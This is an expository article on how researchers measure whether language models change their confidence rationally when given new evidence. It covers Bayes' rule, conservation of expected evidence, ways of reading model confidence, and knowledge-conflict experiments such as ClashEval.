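# Measuring how far language models change their confidence when given new evidence

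## What a rational change in confidence is, and how a model's confidence is read

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. People use such models to answer questions, weigh arguments and forecast events, and they often give the model new material, such as a study, a news report or just an opinion. This material should change the model's answer if it is strong evidence but barely affect it if it is weak. To find out whether that happens, researchers compare the model's confidence in a claim before and after the new material is added to the prompt (the text the model receives).

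Confidence here means the probability, between 0 and 1, that a model assigns to a claim or an answer. The confidence before a given piece of evidence is the prior, the confidence after it is the posterior, and the change between them is the update. These terms don't imply that a model feels sure or unsure of anything. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's "beliefs" to mean only the probability estimates that a prompt draws out of it, which can be consistent or inconsistent with one another regardless of what happens inside the model.

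### Bayes' rule in odds form

The usual standard for an update is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to handle with odds. Odds are the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so a confidence of 0.6 is the same as odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

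posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the claim is that a machine's bearing has cracked, and the prior is 0.6. A test sounds an alarm with probability 0.8 if the bearing has cracked and 0.2 if it has not, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the odds from 1.5 to 6, which is a probability of 6/7, or 0.857. Silence is also evidence. It has probability 0.2 if the bearing has cracked and 0.8 if it has not, so its likelihood ratio is 1/4, which lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.375 and the confidence from 0.6 to 0.273.

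How much confidence should change depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. An alarm with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 would justify the same rise as one with 0.8 and 0.2. A long, vivid, detailed passage justifies almost no change if it would be about as likely to appear whether or not the claim were true.

Many studies take the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication then turns into addition. In natural logarithms, the prior in the example is 0.41, the alarm adds 1.39, and the posterior is 1.79. A second alarm from an unrelated test with the same ratio would add another 1.39 and bring the confidence to 0.96. The second alarm is as strong as the first, but it raises confidence by only 10 percentage points, compared with 26 for the first. The choice of scale can therefore affect whether a model appears to have changed its confidence a lot or a little. For example, going from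 0.95 to 0.99 is a bigger update in log odds than going from 0.6 to 0.857, because it multiplies the odds by about 5.2 rather than 4.

The experimenter can fix the likelihood ratio, for example by drawing balls from an urn with known contents, or the model can supply it. Atwell and colleagues prompt the model for five probabilities: the outcome, the evidence, the outcome given the evidence, the evidence given the outcome, and the evidence given that the outcome does not occur. They use the prior and the last two to compute the posterior that Bayes' rule requires (on the numbers above, 0.48/0.56, which is 0.857 again) and compare it with the posterior the model gave. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) does much the same on the log scale. The expected update is the logarithm of the model's own likelihood ratio, and the observed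 update is the change in its log odds. Neither method needs an answer key, which is a large advantage on moral or political questions, but both check only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model with absurd likelihoods can pass.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the test on the bearing runs, an observer can already work out what their confidence will be afterwards, on average. It is whatever it is now. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence:

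P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The top line holds because the evidence either appears or does not, and the bottom line applies the definition of conditional probability to each term. The right side of the bottom line is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. In the example, the overall probability of the alarm is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, so the average posterior is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6, which equals the prior.

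Someone who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower their confidence on average. They can expect a rise to be more likely than a fall, but only if the fall would be correspondingly larger. Suppose the prior is 0.9, and the evidence has probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. About nine times in ten, the evidence appears and confidence rises to 0.945; otherwise, it falls to 0.474. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel exactly, so the expected confidence equals the prior. The LessWrong entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes this trade-off between the probability of a change and its size, and gives two older names for this identity, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

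The name "conservation of expected evidence" comes from an August 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk. He illustrated the idea with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which judges took both a woman's fear and her calm as proof of guilt. If both outcomes would raise the judges' confidence, it should have been higher before anyone looked. *[SEQ RERUN] Conservation of Expected Evidence* reprints a summary that applies this to research, where one can look for evidence that tests a theory but not for evidence that one expects to confirm it.

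Philosophers had reached a close relative of the rule about twenty years earlier, by asking how far a person should trust their own future opinions. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed the principle of Reflection, which says that a person's confidence in a claim, supposing that their later confidence in it will be r, should be r now. Briggs (2009) explains in *Distorted Reflection* that an agent who obeys the principle has a present confidence equal to their expected future confidence. Van Fraassen argued for the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who breaks it. Critics offered counterexamples. Someone who is certain to take a drug that will make them 99 percent sure they can fly by flapping their arms should not be 99 percent sure of it now. Nor should a person eating spaghetti tonight doubt that they are eating it because they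 know they will later forget the meal. Van Fraassen (1995) replied by generalizing the principle, and remarked that most of the critics' cases resembled that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would derange him.

Briggs repairs Reflection by restricting it to agents who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. The same restriction applies to language models, because conservation is a theorem about updates that follow the rule. If a model's average posterior differs from its prior, one of its updates or the probability it gave to the evidence is wrong, but the theorem doesn't show which. A single update can't violate conservation, because the update the model would have made if the evidence had turned out differently might have offset it, so statistical tests of conservation use many updates at once.

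The weights in the average are the observer's own probabilities, which experimenters can overlook. A researcher who knows the answers and gives the model only true evidence can predict that its confidence will drift towards the truth. This drift doesn't violate the rule, because the model could not predict which way the evidence would point.

### Four ways to read a confidence

The formula needs a number for the model's confidence. Researchers get this number in four main ways, and their choice affects the result more than is desirable.

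**Token probabilities.** A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can look up the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For a claim, researchers commonly use P(True). *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a version in which the model sees the question with its own full answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The confidence is the probability of the token that stands for "True". For a longer answer, a researcher has to combine the token probabilities, for example by taking their geometric mean, which keeps the score from falling just because the answer is long.

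A language model gives the probability of some words, which is not quite the probability that a claim is true. "Holland" and "the Netherlands", for example, split the probability of one answer. Worse, the probability depends on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models to questions from four datasets, kept each answer fixed, and varied only the text in front of it. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the chance that a correct answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

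Evidence has to go into the prompt, so every test of updating changes the text before the answer. Part of a jump in token probability may therefore come from the wording of the evidence rather than its meaning. A sensible control would be an irrelevant passage of the same length and structure in place of the evidence.

Training also affects how closely token confidence matches accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models with and without instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On a broad multiple-choice exam, tuning raised accuracy but widened the average gap between token confidence and accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the chat format added nearly 3 more. Another practical obstacle is that many proprietary models do not expose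 their token probabilities, as *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) notes.

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works on any model, and for claims as well as answers. Atwell and colleagues ask in three ways: once with randomness switched off, several times with randomness on, and by asking how many times out of ten the model would call the claim true.

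Stated confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that 13,121 of 15,000 scores stated by five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters were 90 or above. They also offered the models a bet on the same questions, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Answering gains points on average whenever confidence exceeds two thirds, so a model that was really 90 percent confident would never pass. Yet the models passed in about 27 percent of the cases where they had stated 90 or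 more. Rank correlations between the percentage, a five-step verbal scale and the bet ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, so the three measures barely agreed.

These models are small, and the figures may not apply to the largest current ones. But any model that starts at 95 has only four whole numbers, 96 to 99, to express every strength of favourable evidence short of certainty. If its stated confidence is 100, its log odds are infinite and the analyst has to cap them. Wording also affects stated confidence. Kim and Kang gave models a correct answer in one accepted form and then in another, and the stated confidence differed by 0.114 on average. That is about twice the gap in confidence between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one (0.056).

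**Agreement among repeated samples.** The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and uses the share of replies that give a particular answer as the model's confidence in that answer. This needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't rely on the model to describe its own certainty. Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement with stated confidence on 842 questions. By their measure, agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was also about twice as large (0.070 against 0.037). They suspect the gap was larger because ten samples give only a coarse estimate of confidence.

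Using only a few samples makes changes in confidence hard to measure. With ten samples, the confidence can take only eleven values. In the bearing example, ten samples before the alarm and ten after would give the measured change a standard error of about 0.19, when the change itself is 0.26. Detecting a change reliably takes many questions or many more samples. Replies also vary in wording, so somebody has to decide which ones count as the same answer. A model can also give the same wrong answer all ten times, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

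**A second model that judges the text.** When a model replies in prose, with phrases like "almost certainly" or "there is some reason to think", another model can read the reply and assign a probability. This is often the only practical way to score long answers that contain no number. But the score is based only on how confident the text sounds, and a model with a fluent style may sound confident about everything. The judge's own answer to the question may also influence the score. Kim and Kang cite earlier work on a related problem, in which models acting as evaluators scored their own outputs above those of others. Checking the scores against human readers' judgments and using a judge from a different model family would reduce the risk but not remove it.

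Different ways of reading confidence can lead to different conclusions about how a model treats bad evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now old models, passages of various kinds and read their confidence from token probabilities, stated numbers and repeated samples. When the passage contradicted the correct answer, confidence fell significantly only in GPT-4o's stated numbers. When the passage reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory, confidence rose slightly when measured by token probabilities or repeated samples, but did not change significantly in the stated numbers.

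Another complication in that design is that Kim and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and the answer could change when the passage was added. With an irrelevant passage, GPT-3.5-turbo's average stated confidence on science questions fell from 0.851 to 0.714, but its accuracy also fell, from 0.67 to 0.53, so some of the answers must have changed. Those figures describe how the model behaves overall under the new prompt. Measuring an update in the strict sense requires asking about the same claim before and after the passage is added.

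### Why the prior and the posterior get separate prompts

Many experiments avoid asking for a model's confidence before and after the evidence in the same conversation, although that is the natural way to measure an update. Imran and colleagues, for instance, use separate instances of the model for the prior, the likelihood and the posterior. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that in a single conversation the model's first answer is part of its input when it gives the second, so the second may be a reaction to the first.

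Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that such reactions are large, although they were studying calibration and do not connect their results to updating. They showed models a question with a proposed answer and changed only whether the answer appeared in the model's own turn or the user's. Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by 0.16 on average with P(True), 0.18 with a stated percentage, and 0.27 when the model chose from a scale of verbal labels. An effect of that size could keep a model at its first answer and make a reasonable response to evidence look too small. Repeating a question might also have the opposite effect, if the model treats the repetition as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

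With fresh prompts, neither number can influence the other. The two prompts should be identical apart from the evidence, because Kim and Kang could shift a score a long way by changing the instruction. The method is less realistic, since people talk to models in long conversations. It also doesn't suit experiments on whether a model abandons its answer under pushback, which have to keep that answer visible to the model.

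### Direction, amount and reason

"Does the model update rationally?" runs together three questions, and a model can do well on one while failing another.

A change in confidence can be judged by its direction and its size. Confidence should rise with supporting evidence, fall with opposing evidence, and stay the same when the added text is irrelevant. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the model's confidence goes from 0.6 to 0.7, the direction is right, but the log odds have moved only about a third as far as they should, which is under-updating. A move to 0.95 would be over-updating, because the log odds would have moved nearly twice as far as they should. When the likelihood ratio is not given and has to be worked out from data, the right size also depends on the weight of the prior, meaning how many new observations it is worth.

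Imran and colleagues report the direction and size of updates separately. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, observed and expected updates pointed the same way in 74.7 percent of cases, while the slope of observed on expected updates was 0.457, where exact Bayesian updating would give 1. Their main measure is the correlation between the two, which was 0.739 for this model, but halving every update would leave a correlation unchanged, so the size of updates has to be reported separately. They don't explain the low slope, but they suspect it is related to their evidence sentences being far less probable, as strings of words, than the names the model was choosing between. If so, some of the shortfall comes from using token probabilities to measure confidence.

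A model's confidence can move by the right amount for the wrong reason. Suppose the evidence should raise a model's confidence from 0.6 to 0.857, but on its own raises it only to 0.75. If the user adds "I'm sure this is true" and the model's confidence rises to 0.857, the model scores perfectly on direction and amount, but only because its deference to the user cancels its tendency to under-update. This pattern, which Atwell and colleagues call "right-for-the-wrong-reason", is hard to detect because a user's opinion can be real evidence, and a rational observer would give it some weight. To isolate deference, Atwell and colleagues present the same opinion once as an unnamed other person's and once as the user's own, and compare how far each moves the model's confidence. Any extra movement in the second case comes from who is speaking, since the opinion is the same.

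## Experiments that contradict what the model already believes

The most direct way to test whether a model responds to evidence is to contradict its answer and see whether the answer changes. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when text in the prompt disagrees with the answer the model gives without that text. These conflicts are common in practice because many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. A retrieved document can lead the model to correct an outdated answer or to replace a correct answer with a false one.

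The experiment usually has four steps. The researcher asks a question with no accompanying text and records the answer. They keep the cases that suit the test, such as those the model got right. They put a passage that supports a different answer into the prompt and ask again. Then they count how often the model repeats its first answer, how often it adopts the passage's answer, and how often it gives some other answer. A common summary is the memorization ratio:

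memorization ratio = repeated answers / (repeated answers + adopted answers)

The ratio ignores answers that match neither the model's original answer nor the passage's, and there can be many of these. A model that repeats its original answer 20 times in 100, adopts the passage's answer 20 times and gives a different answer 60 times has a ratio of 0.5, the same as a model that repeats its original answer 50 times and adopts the passage's 50 times.

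### From swapped names to real documents

The ratio comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions answered by a person, place, organization, date or number, and replaced every mention of the answer in the accompanying passage with something else, usually of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. Their main model was T5, further trained to answer questions from a passage. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage, and counted it as memorization when the model gave the same answer after the passage was altered. They did not ask the questions without a passage.

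When given altered passages, a model trained on Natural Questions, a large set of real questions from people, still gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time. A model trained on questions about news stories did so up to 75 percent of the time. Larger models did this more often. On questions that were in the training data or had answers found there, the rate rose from under 15 percent for the smallest T5 model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50 percent for the largest, with 11 billion.

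Longpre and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on memory, but their results suggest that training caused much of this reliance. When they mixed altered passages into the training data, the ratio on questions from the training set fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a similar result for a model trained to read several passages at once. That model's ratio stayed below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and 8.5 percent on a set of trivia questions.

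Perhaps the altered passages were just poor evidence. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a text that calls London the capital of the USA and then says it has the Washington Monument. A botched edit explains such a text better than a change of capital does, so its likelihood ratio in favour of London is low, and a model that disregards it may be reading well. To get more convincing passages, they had ChatGPT write them from scratch, and they screened the cases more strictly than earlier studies had:

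1. They asked each model for an answer and for a paragraph of background supporting it, and dropped the questions it could not answer.
2. They chose a rival answer and had ChatGPT invent a paragraph supporting that.
3. A separate model checked that each paragraph really implied its answer.
4. They showed each model its own paragraph and dropped the case if it now answered differently, on the grounds that its first answer had not been firm. On PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and works, this happened in 4.7 percent of cases for ChatGPT and 16.6 percent for the open model Vicuna-33B.

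Models that had kept their memorized answers when names were swapped now abandoned them. When the models were given two invented passages that contradicted the memorized answer and none that supported it, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT and 8.9 percent for GPT-4.

The same models seemed to resist changing their answers when the evidence was mixed. With one passage on each side, the ratio was 43.0 percent for ChatGPT and 65.4 percent for GPT-4. With two passages against its memorized answer and one for it, GPT-4 still repeated that answer about half the time (50.3 percent). Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but that conclusion seems premature for the evenly balanced case. By Bayes' rule, two passages of equal and opposite strength cancel and leave the model at its prior, which favoured the memorized answer in every case that passed the screening. An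 ideal updater would have repeated that answer every time, so ChatGPT's 43 percent looks more like too little reliance on the prior than too much, unless the invented passages were stronger. The two-against-one result is better evidence of confirmation bias. If the supporting passage cancels one opposing passage, one opposing passage remains, and that was usually enough to change the answer when it appeared alone. But two passages invented by the same program for the same false answer are hardly independent, so the second may deserve much less weight than the first.

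A more clear-cut failure is that the order of the passages strongly affected the open model Llama2-7B. Given the same two passages, its ratio was 33.3 percent when the one supporting its memory came first and 82.8 percent when it came last. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed with the order.

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested the reverse case, in which the model was wrong and the passage was right. The researchers collected questions that a model answered wrongly from memory, removed those where the wrong answer didn't contradict the document, and then gave the model the real document. For example, one model had answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but according to the document it was cholera. Across six sets of questions, the three open models in the main analysis kept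 their wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases. They didn't always change to the right one, though. For Llama2-7B, on average 77.0 percent of the new answers were correct and 21.3 percent were wrong in a new way.

The few wrong answers that models kept after reading the document often appeared somewhere in it. For example, one model had answered that Beyoncé was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and the document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. To test whether the mention itself was responsible, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after the document, under the words "Unrelated text". On one set of questions, this raised the share of cases in which Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer from 0.4 to 12.0 percent. Text labelled as unrelated should carry no weight as evidence, so some of the apparent reliance on memory is a response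 to seeing the answer in the text.

The fall from 75 percent in 2021 to a few percent in 2024 does not establish a trend in how models respond to evidence, because the later studies used different models, better passages and other prompts, and the 2024 study included only wrong answers. A model is probably less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, which would make the wrong ones easier to overturn.

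### ClashEval: how strong the prior was and how odd the claim

By Bayes' rule, whether a model switches its answer should depend on how confident it was before and how believable the new claim is. A count of switches over a whole dataset doesn't show either. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured both. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. They then put false answers into the passages, varying how absurd they were. They multiplied most numbers by ten different factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They altered names to three degrees, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

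In one example, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. It answered 20 mg without a passage. It changed its answer to match when the passage gave 30 or 45 mg, but stayed at 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

The study included both correct and incorrect passages. This matters because a model could score perfectly on the incorrect ones by ignoring everything it reads. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model followed the passage.

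| Model | Own answer right, passage wrong | Own answer wrong, passage right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 84.1 |

GPT-4o followed a wrong passage almost twice as often as Claude Opus, but the two models accepted corrections equally often. Opus was therefore resisting selectively, not generally reluctant to change its answers. Both models date from 2024 or earlier and have long been superseded, so this difference is not evidence about the same companies' current models.

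To measure the prior, Wu and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in the model's first answer, which they could do for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. They sorted the answers into ten bins by this probability and plotted how often the model followed the passage in each. In all six subjects, the model followed the passage less often when its first answer had a higher probability, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, raising the first answer's probability by 10 percentage points made the model about 4.5 points less likely to follow the passage. At the shallowest, the model followed the passage only about 10 points less often when it was nearly certain than when it was nearly guessing. The effect is in the right direction but smaller than one might hope. Part of the reason may be that token probability is a noisy measure of confidence, and noise in a measure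 flattens any slope plotted against it.

The further the planted value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. This also agrees with Bayes' rule, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a dose of 30 mg, 0.02 to 45 mg and one in a million to 300 mg, and that reference pages are right 95 percent of the time, with their errors spread evenly over 50 other values. A page that gives 45 mg has probability 0.95 if the dose is 45 mg and 0.001 if it is 30 mg, so the likelihood ratio is 950. The prior odds were 45 to 1 against 45 mg, so the model should now favour it by about 21 to 1. A page that gives 300 mg has the same likelihood ratio, but the prior odds against 300 mg were 900,000 to 1, so the model should still favour 30 mg by nearly 950 to 1.

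On these assumptions, a model that accepts the page about 45 mg and rejects the page about 300 mg is responding correctly, even though both pages are false. So GPT-4o's 60.8 percent is an error rate, but not necessarily a rate of over-updating. Most of the passages were doctored, and the model had no way to detect this. Wu and colleagues warn that their dataset contains far more errors than a model would normally encounter. How much trust a passage deserves depends on who wrote it, which the experiment left unstated.

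There is still evidence that the models, when choosing an answer, did not make full use of what their token probabilities showed about the strength of their priors. Wu and colleagues compared the token probability of each model's answer without the passage to that of its answer with the passage, and kept the answer with the higher probability. Because the two sets of probabilities were distributed quite differently, they also tried comparing percentile ranks. Using ranks raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, though it also made the model keep more wrong answers when the passage was right.

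### Scoring the whole distribution of answers

A passage can change a model's probabilities a good deal without changing its top answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that register such changes. The persuasion score of a passage c for a question q compares the probability of every possible answer a with and without the passage:

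persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score over all passages, weighted by how probable each passage is:

susceptibility(q) = Σ𝒸 p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

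Suppose a question has two possible answers, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a passage brings them to 0.5 and 0.5. The persuasion score is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51 nats

A score of zero would mean that the passage changed nothing.

The score measures how far the model's confidence moves, but not in which direction. If two possible answers start at a probability of 0.5 each, a passage that raises the true one to 0.9 and a passage that lowers it to 0.1 both score 0.37 nats. When the model already favours one answer, a passage supporting that answer can score much lower than one contradicting it. If the favoured answer starts at 0.9, a passage that raises it to 1 scores only 0.11 nats, while one that lowers it to 0 scores 2.30. A low score can therefore mean that the passage was weak, that the model gave strong evidence little weight, or that the passage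 supported the answer the model already favoured.

Du and colleagues derive the baseline, p(a | q), by averaging over the passages that might precede the question. The average posterior therefore equals the prior by construction, so their framework cannot test whether a model violates conservation of expected evidence. Their scores measure how much a model's answers depend on what it reads, and were not designed to show whether that dependence is rational.

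They work fairly well for that narrower purpose. Du and colleagues applied them to the Pythia models, which are open models with up to 12 billion parameters, using questions on 122 kinds of fact. Half of the people, places and other things in the questions were real, and GPT-4 invented the rest. Passages that mentioned the subject of the question were nearly always more persuasive than those that did not. Adding "Definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive for most yes–no questions but for few open ones. This suggests that the word made "Yes" more likely as the next token and did not strengthen the claim itself.

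Answers about familiar subjects were harder to change. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real subjects had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes–no questions. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). The pattern makes sense, because a belief based on more observations should be harder to change. Xie and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its memorized answer and one contradicting it. For the most popular subjects, it kept the memorized answer about 80 percent of the time.

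### The task and the wording

By 2025, studies had produced apparently opposite findings, with models relying on memory in some and following any well-written passage in others. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue in *Task Matters* that the studies disagreed partly because they had set different tasks. They kept the facts the same and compared five tasks: copying a sentence from the passage, answering from the passage alone, answering from memory while ignoring the passage, and two that called for both the passage and memory.

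Each passage supported the answer the model gave from memory, offered a plausible alternative, or offered an absurd one. For example, if a model answered that the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, were carved by boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact, the plausible alternative was that Mars's gravity caused them, and the absurd one was that a dance party did. The plausible passages came from existing collections of questions with more than one defensible answer.

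Passages that contradicted a model's memory hardly affected copying, but they hurt every model's performance on the other tasks. The most striking figures come from the memory-only task and from GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 and the most recent one tested. Its accuracy was 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8 percent when the passage was absurd, and 33.7 percent when the passage was a plausible contradiction. The prompt had told it to disregard the passage, so obedience cannot explain why it switched answers. Memory also interfered when the task was to answer from the passage alone, and GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on agreeing ones.

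The effect of plausibility varied across experiments. When Sun and colleagues supplied an agreeing passage and a contradicting one without saying which to trust, all six models scored higher if the contradiction was absurd. They take this as a sign that models don't simply rely on the more credible text. However, models had to report both answers to score well, and an absurd contradiction may just be easier to notice.

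The exact wording of the prompt matters at least as much as the task. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated a 2023 experiment on 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. They confirmed several of the earlier findings, but the effects were weaker. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often. In 17 of the 31 models, the prompt overrode the memorized answer less often for better-known countries, but this effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two of the largest. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent paragraph raised the share of answers that followed the text in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points.

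The researchers also tested the models without any conflicting evidence and found that some of the smaller ones had no memorized answer to contradict. The GPT-2 models never fell back on memory when asked who wrote the books in the test, but this was because none of them could answer from memory, not because they responded well to new evidence. Recording a model's first answer before introducing a contradiction makes it possible to identify these cases.

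The researchers then changed the last few words of the prompt but kept the same false statement. Qwen3-14B favoured the memorized capital in 0.0 percent of prompts when the question took the usual question-and-answer form, and in 95.0 percent when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". An experimenter who had used only one of these forms would have concluded that the model always accepts the false statement or almost always resists it.

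Two smaller tests on the Pythia models bear directly on whether switching is a response to evidence:

- **Repetition.** A second copy of the same sentence tells a reader almost nothing new. Yet printing the false statement twice brought the share of answers that followed it to between 85 and 97 percent in every Pythia model. With one copy it had been 29 percent for the model with 2.8 billion parameters and 51 percent for the one with 12 billion.
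- **Negation.** A statement that the capital of Poland is *not* London should make London less likely. The 160-million-parameter model favoured the planted city in 96 percent of prompts when the statement affirmed it and in 97 percent when the statement denied it. In the largest Pythia model, the denial cut the figure from 51 to 9 percent.

The smallest model clearly responded to the presence of a city's name and not to what the sentence claimed. Larger models did respond to the claim, but the repetition result suggests that the mere presence of the words still influenced them. Fouilhé and colleagues gave all the models raw text without the chat format and, in the main test, allowed them only ten tokens to answer, so models that normally reason at length before answering could not do so. The figures for those models may be a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary use.

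### What a switched answer measures

Counting how often a model switches answers can miss large changes in confidence while recording small ones, because an answer switches only when another becomes more probable. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If a passage lowers the model's confidence in its first answer from 0.55 to 0.45, the answer switches, although evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 would justify the change. If another passage lowers that confidence from 0.99 to 0.55, the answer stays the same, although justifying the change would take a likelihood ratio of about 81.

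Longpre and colleagues also compared the model's confidence on the original and altered passages. When the model kept its original answer, its confidence was lower with the altered passage about 62 to 67 percent of the time on Natural Questions, and 76 percent of the time on news questions. So the model's confidence had moved in the right direction for at least some of the answers that counted as stubborn. However, the comparison shows only the direction of the change, not its size, and its starting point was a passage that supported the answer rather than a prompt without any passage.

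Instructions cause a separate problem. An example prompt from Kortukov and colleagues tells the model to answer by "extracting information directly from the context", which makes switching the correct response. A person given that instruction on a reading test would write "cholera" whatever they believed about Tesla, and the answer would not show that they had changed their mind. Similarly, the low rates at which the models in that study kept wrong answers show that the models can read and follow instructions, but don't show what probability they would have given to cholera if asked. ClashEval's standard prompt, which tells the model to use the retrieved text, is milder but also encourages switching. When Wu and colleagues compared prompts on GPT-4, a version that required strict adherence to the text produced more switching. A version that invited the model to use its own judgment produced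 less, and switching fell more steeply as the prior grew stronger, so the slope depends partly on the prompt.

The memory-only task of Sun and colleagues avoids this problem because its instruction discourages switching. But a perfect score requires the model to give the passage no weight, and a rational reader would give some weight to a plausible, well-sourced contradiction. The task does establish that passages affect answers even when the model has been told to ignore them.

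A better version of the design would record the probability of both answers with and without the passage, give no instruction about which source to trust, and vary the wording enough to show how much of any change comes from the phrasing. The likelihood ratio of the passage would still be unknown. For example, Xie and colleagues showed ChatGPT a fluent paragraph stating that Néma, a town in Mauritania, was the capital of the Kingdom of France, and nobody can quantify how strong that paragraph is as evidence. The experiment can therefore show whether a model's confidence changed, and in which direction, but not whether it changed too much.

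## Experiments with counted evidence and an exact right answer

Researchers can calculate the likelihood ratio of a coin toss, but not of a paragraph that names the wrong capital of France. If one coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and another 50 percent, a head is 1.4 times as probable from the first as from the second. When the evidence is coin tosses, researchers therefore know the correct posterior exactly and can measure whether a model changes its confidence too much or too little.

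The usual problem involves a coin with a fixed but unknown probability of heads. The observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula above is the average of θ when each possible value is weighted by θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k), which is proportional to the probability of seeing k heads in n tosses if θ is the true value. The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as one head and one tail seen before the experiment began.

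An observer who has seen one head in two tosses predicts heads with probability 2/4, and one who has seen twenty heads in forty predicts heads with probability 21/42, so both start at 0.5. Each then sees sixteen more tosses, of which twelve land heads. The first observer has now seen 13 heads in 18 tosses and should move to 14/20, or 0.70. The second has seen 32 in 56 and should move only to 33/58, or 0.57. The same evidence should move the first observer almost three times as far because the first observer's original prediction rested on 2 tosses and the second's on 40.

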